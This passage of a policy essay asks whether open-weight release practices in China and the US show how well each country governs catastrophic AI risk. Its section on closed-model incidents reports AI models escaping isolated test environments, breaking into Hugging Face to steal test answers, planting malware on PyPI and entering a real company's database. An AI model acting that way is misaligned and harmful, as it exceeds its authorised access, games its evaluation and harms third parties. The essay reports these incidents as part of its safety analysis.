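| Has it stopped one? | No known case | No known open-weight case; closed models withdrawn in June 2026 |

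The public record is better evidence of what the US government requires before weights are published than of what the Chinese government requires. Anthropic told its customers why Mythos 5 had become unavailable, and newspapers printed the Commerce Secretary's letter. If a Chinese official had phoned a developer and asked it to keep a model closed, outsiders might never have found out.

Neither government can stop a release in the other country. Beijing had no say over Muse Spark Open, and Washington could at most have made K3.1 Pro harder to get from American companies. MacCarthy therefore wants the two governments to cooperate on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. The channel could help them respond to an attack that used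 an open-weight model, but it gives neither government a way to object before the other's companies release a model.

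## Whether release practices indicate how well a country governs catastrophic risk

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of so capable a model, as Cheung and Wang report. Many people would go further and conclude that Beijing does not take catastrophic risk seriously. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

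1. Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's controls for good.
2. The models that companies now publish are capable enough for this to matter.
3. A country that governed catastrophic risk carefully would make sure such models passed strong tests first.
4. Chinese developers publish stronger models than American developers do, after less testing.
5. So China governs catastrophic risk worse than the United States.

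Each of the four premises has serious defenders, though most of them stop short of the conclusion.

### Losing control of published weights

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats publication as the point where the developer loses control, so what the developer does beforehand matters more. Cheung and Wang report that Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, raised the same worry about loss of control in May 2026 at a roundtable held by a court within China's Supreme People's Court.

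One objection is that developers never held many of the controls. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. That system includes the files and tools an AI agent may use, and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A bank that runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an agent decides these things itself. Webster adds that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity, so most people depend on a hosting company.

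These controls work well against accidents and careless users, but they do little against someone who means harm and has the hardware to run the model, because that person sets the agent's permissions. The premise is therefore sound if it refers to the developer's own controls. But it applies just as much to Meta's Muse Spark Open as to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it doesn't distinguish the two countries.

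### Whether the published models are dangerous enough

In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (July 2026) wrote that many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos, but that a match "might be around the corner". UK AISI has since found that K3.1 Pro is about as good as Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks. Companies now publish some models that could cause harm, at least through hacking.

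Webster points out that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. That still counts against the premise for well-defended targets, but it is less convincing for small targets because models are starting to supply the skill too. Kimi K3 once completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network after testers gave it a goal and a way in.

A break-in at a small company is still far less serious than an attack that causes mass casualties, and the public evidence on biological weapons mostly concerns models' knowledge. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hall reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during its break-in because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The evidence supports the premise well for serious crime and much less for catastrophe, though each stronger release makes it more plausible.

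### Whether careful governance requires strong tests

The argument for testing models before releasing their weights is that a release cannot be undone. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and object that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments that cover what a model could do after malicious retraining.

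According to the same document, researchers don't yet know how to estimate this rigorously. A government could reasonably hesitate to require a test that nobody is sure how to run. It could also choose one of the alternatives Webster describes, such as ordering developers to filter their data or waiting to see which dangers American companies meet first.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, objects for a different reason. He doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people, who could get comparable ones elsewhere. On this view, a country that requires tests bears the full burden of testing but gains little safety.

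Stoica's point is strong for a model that only matches what the public can already download, but it fails for one that would become the strongest available to download, because people could otherwise get an equivalent only through a closed developer, with its filters and bans. Even an imperfect test is worth running before such a release. Watching American developers first does not protect against a danger that appears only once people have the weights.

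For models near the frontier, release practices do indicate how well a country governs catastrophic risk. Neither China nor the United States requires an independent test for catastrophic risk before a company publishes a model's weights, which counts against both governments.

### Whether Chinese developers publish stronger models after less testing

The claim about strength is true as of December 2026, when the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one, but it was false in mid-2024, when Meta's Llama was the leading family of open-weight models.

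The claim about testing is harder to establish. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 of "some evidence" that Chinese developers may pay less attention to AI safety than American ones. They cite a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek and some independent tests that got past DeepSeek's safeguards. This evidence covers only one company, and it measures how well the safeguards worked, not how much testing the company did before release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that China may distribute "more dangerous models" around the world, and links the phrase to CAISI's assessment of one Z.ai model.

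American developers' safety reporting also has gaps. In the survey of ten developers by Casper and colleagues, only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation. Four other American companies reported none, and neither did the Chinese companies. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

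DeepSeek narrowed the gap in written commitments on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek will compare each unreleased model with the best existing ones and place it in one of three tiers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the conditions for each tier.

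| Tier | The model's ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

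DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model on its own website and API, so a model that is safe enough to host may still be too dangerous to publish. It also tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, because downloaded models don't include them (TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026)). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026)).

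This is much more specific than the collective promises DeepSeek had signed before, but the policy has three weaknesses.

A model tested without filters still has its refusal training, which an attacker would also remove, so the test is not a tampering evaluation. Press accounts of the policy describe removing the filters but do not mention retraining the model.

The boundary between L1 and L2 also moves whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. K3.1 Pro may now set that boundary for hacking. If so, DeepSeek could publish any model weaker at hacking under its standard procedure, even though K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that had alarmed governments a few months earlier. The L3 boundary also rises if closed models improve quickly.

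DeepSeek makes these decisions itself, through a committee of at least seven members from management, security, legal, product and other teams. Outside experts may join when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Meta's framework has some numerical thresholds, but Meta also makes its decisions internally, through its own executives.

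The premise is therefore partly right. Chinese developers publish stronger open-weight models, and a few American companies have documented more testing. The claim that Chinese developers test less fits the published record of 2025 better than it fits the promises of December 2026, but two days after the new policy was introduced, no DeepSeek flagship model had yet gone through the new process.

### What makes an indicator good

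Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on open releases being a good indicator of weak governance. For that, open releases must be clearly more common in badly governed countries than in well-governed ones, and no other cause, such as a shortage of chips, should be equally able to produce them in both kinds of country.

The probabilities below illustrate this point. All the figures are invented, because there is no data set of countries from which to measure them.

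Suppose 100 countries have weak governance of catastrophic risk and 100 have strong governance, and developers release the weights of their flagship models in 70 of the weak countries and 50 of the strong ones. Of the 120 countries with open-weight flagships, 70 have weak governance, or 58 percent. Learning that a country's developers release their flagship weights therefore raises the probability that its governance is weak from 50 to 58 percent.

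Now suppose that computing power is scarce in all 200 countries, so most developers want other companies to host their models. Open flagships become more common in both groups, appearing in 90 of the weakly governed countries and 85 of the strongly governed ones. The estimated chance that a country with an open flagship is weakly governed is then 90 out of 175, or 51 percent, so an observer learns almost nothing about a country's governance from seeing one.

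The lack of a published tampering evaluation is a better indicator of weak governance. If 90 of the weakly governed countries and 40 of the strongly governed ones have not published one, the estimated probability that a country without one is weakly governed is 90 out of 130, or 69 percent.

| Observation (invented figures) | Weakly governed countries with it | Strongly governed countries with it | Chance of weak governance, starting from 50% |
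|---|---|---|---|
| Open flagships | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Open flagships, where computing power is scarce | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| No published tampering evaluation | 90% | 40% | 69% |

Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two percentages. That ratio is 1.4 in the first row, about 1.06 in the second and 2.25 in the third. An indicator with a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, even if it looks striking.

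How sure a person ends up also depends on how sure they were at the start. Someone who was already 80 percent sure that China governs the risk badly would be only 81 percent sure after applying the second row. Some people may find open releases such convincing evidence because the releases fit a view they already held.

Webster makes the related point that Beijing's continued tolerance of open releases is puzzling only to someone whose theory predicted that it would stop them, and that the theory may be wrong.

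On the same invented figures, a published tampering evaluation would be more informative than a missing one. Ten weakly governed countries and 60 strongly governed ones would have one, so the chance that a country with an evaluation is weakly governed would fall to 14 percent. These figures make sense only for countries whose developers publish capable weights, because a company that keeps its models closed has much less reason to run the test. They also count a country as having an evaluation if a single company publishes one, so OpenAI's gpt-oss study alone would qualify the United States.

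### From companies to countries

Individual companies decide how to release their models, so their choices don't directly show how well a country governs catastrophic risk. Practices also vary too much within each country for national governance to determine them. In China, ByteDance keeps its main models closed while DeepSeek releases the weights of every flagship model, and in the United States, Anthropic and Thinking Machines differ just as much. Meinhardt and colleagues trace much of the Chinese variation to size and infrastructure. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai put their limited resources into one flagship, while Alibaba can support a range of models on its own cloud.

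Changes in a developer's release practices over time are an even better test. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, withheld those of Muse Spark a year later and published those of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. National governance would explain these changes only if the US had become more careful and then less careful again within eighteen months. Federal law required no test before an open release at any point in that period. California's transparency law took effect in January 2026, before both of the later decisions, so it can't explain why they differed. China's main rules for AI services were almost two years old when Moonshot and Z.ai began publishing the weights of their flagship models in July 2025, so those rules don't explain the timing either.

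Companies may decide which models to release, but governments choose to allow those releases. A government that lets its companies publish the world's strongest open-weight models can therefore reasonably be held partly responsible for the result.

But the US government also let Meta release open-weight models, and its voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. Allowing such releases would reflect worse on China than on the United States only if Beijing had tolerated a larger danger than Washington would have. K3.1 Pro is the best candidate for such a case, since no American company has released an open-weight model as capable. No one knows whether Washington would have stopped such a release, because it has never had to decide.

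Much of a country's governance also doesn't appear in its release record. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. Official attitudes to openness may be changing too. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) argues that open weights have suited Beijing and the industry so far but that limits may now be necessary. If Beijing set such limits tomorrow, the models already published would still circulate, and the release record would look as bad as it does today.

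### When closed models cause the trouble

Events in 2026 are strong evidence against the converse inference, that a country must be governing the risk well if its companies keep their best models closed.

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and confined them to an isolated environment where they could install software packages only through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from a live database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and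 stopped it.

Anthropic found four cases of its own, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 planted malware on PyPI, the site that supplies most software written in the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

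UK AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, which gave the model internet access by design (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The same month, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted this as the third such case in recent weeks.

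OpenAI and Anthropic, whose caution about publishing is supposed to show good governance, had not made any of the models involved available for public download. Withholding the weights did not prevent the break-ins, and a rule about publication would not have either, because the models acted from inside the companies' own tests. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

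The incidents are a limited counterexample because no one died and the companies had switched off safeguards that their customers' versions have. The incidents also involved loss of control during testing, whereas the main argument against open weights is the risk of misuse by strangers. A company could handle one of these dangers well and the other badly.

Because OpenAI controlled the weights, it was able to deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards and restrict researchers' access to it. Moonshot could not do that with the copies of Kimi K3 that other people hold. The incidents therefore support the premise that publication is irreversible, but they also undermine the idea that keeping weights private is enough.

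However, these incidents are publicly known because the companies reported them, so counting them doesn't show that the US governs the risk worse. A country with honest reporting can easily look worse than one without it. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The public record contains no comparable disclosures from Chinese developers, which could mean that there were no incidents, that nobody looked for them or that nobody reported them.

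The same reasoning applies to closed models, again with invented figures. Among countries whose companies earn large profits from closed models, 85 percent of the weakly governed and 90 percent of the strongly governed might keep their flagship models closed. Learning that such a country's flagships are closed would then lower the estimated chance that it is weakly governed only from 50 to 49 percent. Profit explains why US developers keep their flagships closed about as well as the chip shortage explains why Chinese developers release theirs openly.

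### Openness as an argument for chip controls

If a shortage of advanced chips helped cause China's open releases, then the US policy of denying it those chips is partly responsible for them. Citing the releases as proof that China is reckless, and therefore that the policy is right, would then be partly circular.

The more the controls contributed to Chinese releases, the more serious this circularity is. They probably strengthened a motive that DeepSeek's success with R1 had already revealed, and companies without a chip shortage have also published weights. So the controls don't excuse every Chinese release, but they make openness weaker evidence of recklessness, because a careful company short of chips would also have reason to publish.

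Another argument for the controls is that capable open-weight models are dangerous whatever their developers' motives, and that fewer chips mean weaker models. This argument avoids the problem because it doesn't assume that China is reckless. But if the controls make Chinese models weaker and also make companies more likely to publish them, the total danger could rise or fall, and no one has measured which. The effect of relaxing the controls is also uncertain, since companies with enough chips to serve all their customers might publish less while building stronger models. This uncertainty doesn't affect arguments for chip controls that rest on military power.

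Scarce chips are also a poor excuse for skipping tests. Removing refusals takes so little compute that a company able to train Kimi K3 can test the model without them. Testing whether new dangerous abilities can be added, as OpenAI did, takes far more compute, and a company short of chips might fairly do less of it. A missing tampering evaluation is better evidence about risk governance than an open release, mainly because a chip shortage is a much better explanation for the release.

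Hedlin argues that if Washington proposed joint safety rules for open-weight models while having no frontier ones itself, Beijing might see the proposal as a pretext for holding back China's industry. He therefore wants the United States to publish more capable open-weight models, with better safeguards, and share the methods with China. Although he is one of the writers most worried about Chinese releases, his concern is the safety of the published models rather than their openness.

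### Better indicators

Four other observations would say more about governance than the share of flagships that a country's developers publish.

| Indicator | China | United States | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published tampering evaluation | None among the developers surveyed in 2025 | OpenAI's, for gpt-oss | Companies may run tests and keep the results private |
| Outside testing before the weights come out | Z.ai's security partners, for GLM-5.3; probably UK AISI and CAISI, for Kimi K3 | SecureBio, for gpt-oss | The testers may be friendly or short of time |
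| A release stopped or delayed on safety grounds | GLM-5.4, whose weights Z.ai is still withholding | gpt-oss, delayed in July 2025 | "Safety" can be a polite name for a commercial or technical delay |
| Legal power to stop a release | Almost certain | Probable | The power may exist for censorship or trade |

Tampering evaluations address the right question for open weights, and a company can't easily fake a detailed one. But a missing evaluation is hard to interpret, because a company could have several reasons for not publishing one. Bengio and colleagues also warn that safeguards that work in principle don't ensure safety, because developers adopt them unevenly. Developers adopt tests unevenly too, so one excellent study by OpenAI is little evidence of what Meta or Amazon did.

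Outside testing helps address the problem of companies evaluating their own models, if it happens early enough to affect the release. Concordia published its study of DeepSeek's August model in late November, months after the weights became public, so its findings can influence the next release but not that one. The joint test of Kimi K3 seems to have begun before the weights were released, but the British and American governments ran it, so it is better evidence of their diligence than of Chinese governance.

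When a company stops a release for safety reasons, that is probably the most telling sign, because the company gives up money and attention. Policies are easy to write, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, cautions that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. The article presents DeepSeek's policy as part of a trend among AI companies and cites two recent American decisions. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

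Those pauses are real sacrifices, and no Chinese developer has announced anything similar. But they concern the training of closed models, so they don't show what either company would do with a dangerous open model. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.4 is more relevant. The delay will look like good governance if Z.ai eventually publishes the weights with a convincing account of what it fixed, but revenue will be the better explanation if it keeps selling the model and never mentions the hardening again.

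Legal power to stop a release is the only one of the four indicators that applies to a whole country, but it is a very poor way to tell good governance from bad. Beijing could almost certainly stop a release because it can stop its companies from doing most things. In June 2026 the American government was still debating how to allow the release of Anthropic's closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared for anyone to download (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). Washington had shown that it could act quickly against a closed model, but it had no settled way of deciding which models were too dangerous. The threat-actor taxonomy finds the same gap in both Britain and the United States, where official bodies have recognised that restricting open releases at the frontier is among the strongest safeguards available, but there is no clear mechanism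 for turning that recognition into a decision.

A government's power to stop releases is good evidence of how well it governs catastrophic risk when it ties that power to a stated threshold and a test, and then uses it. Neither China nor the United States has done this. Until one does, the company-level indicators are the best evidence available, and they describe a country only to the extent that most of its leading developers meet them.

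DeepSeek's next flagship model will be an early chance to judge a developer's release practices. Its model card is supposed to state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. Outsiders will be able to see whether DeepSeek retrained the model to remove its refusals for those evaluations or only switched off the filters, and whether anyone independent tested it before release. If the model matches the leading closed models in hacking, they will also see whether DeepSeek is willing to withhold its weights.
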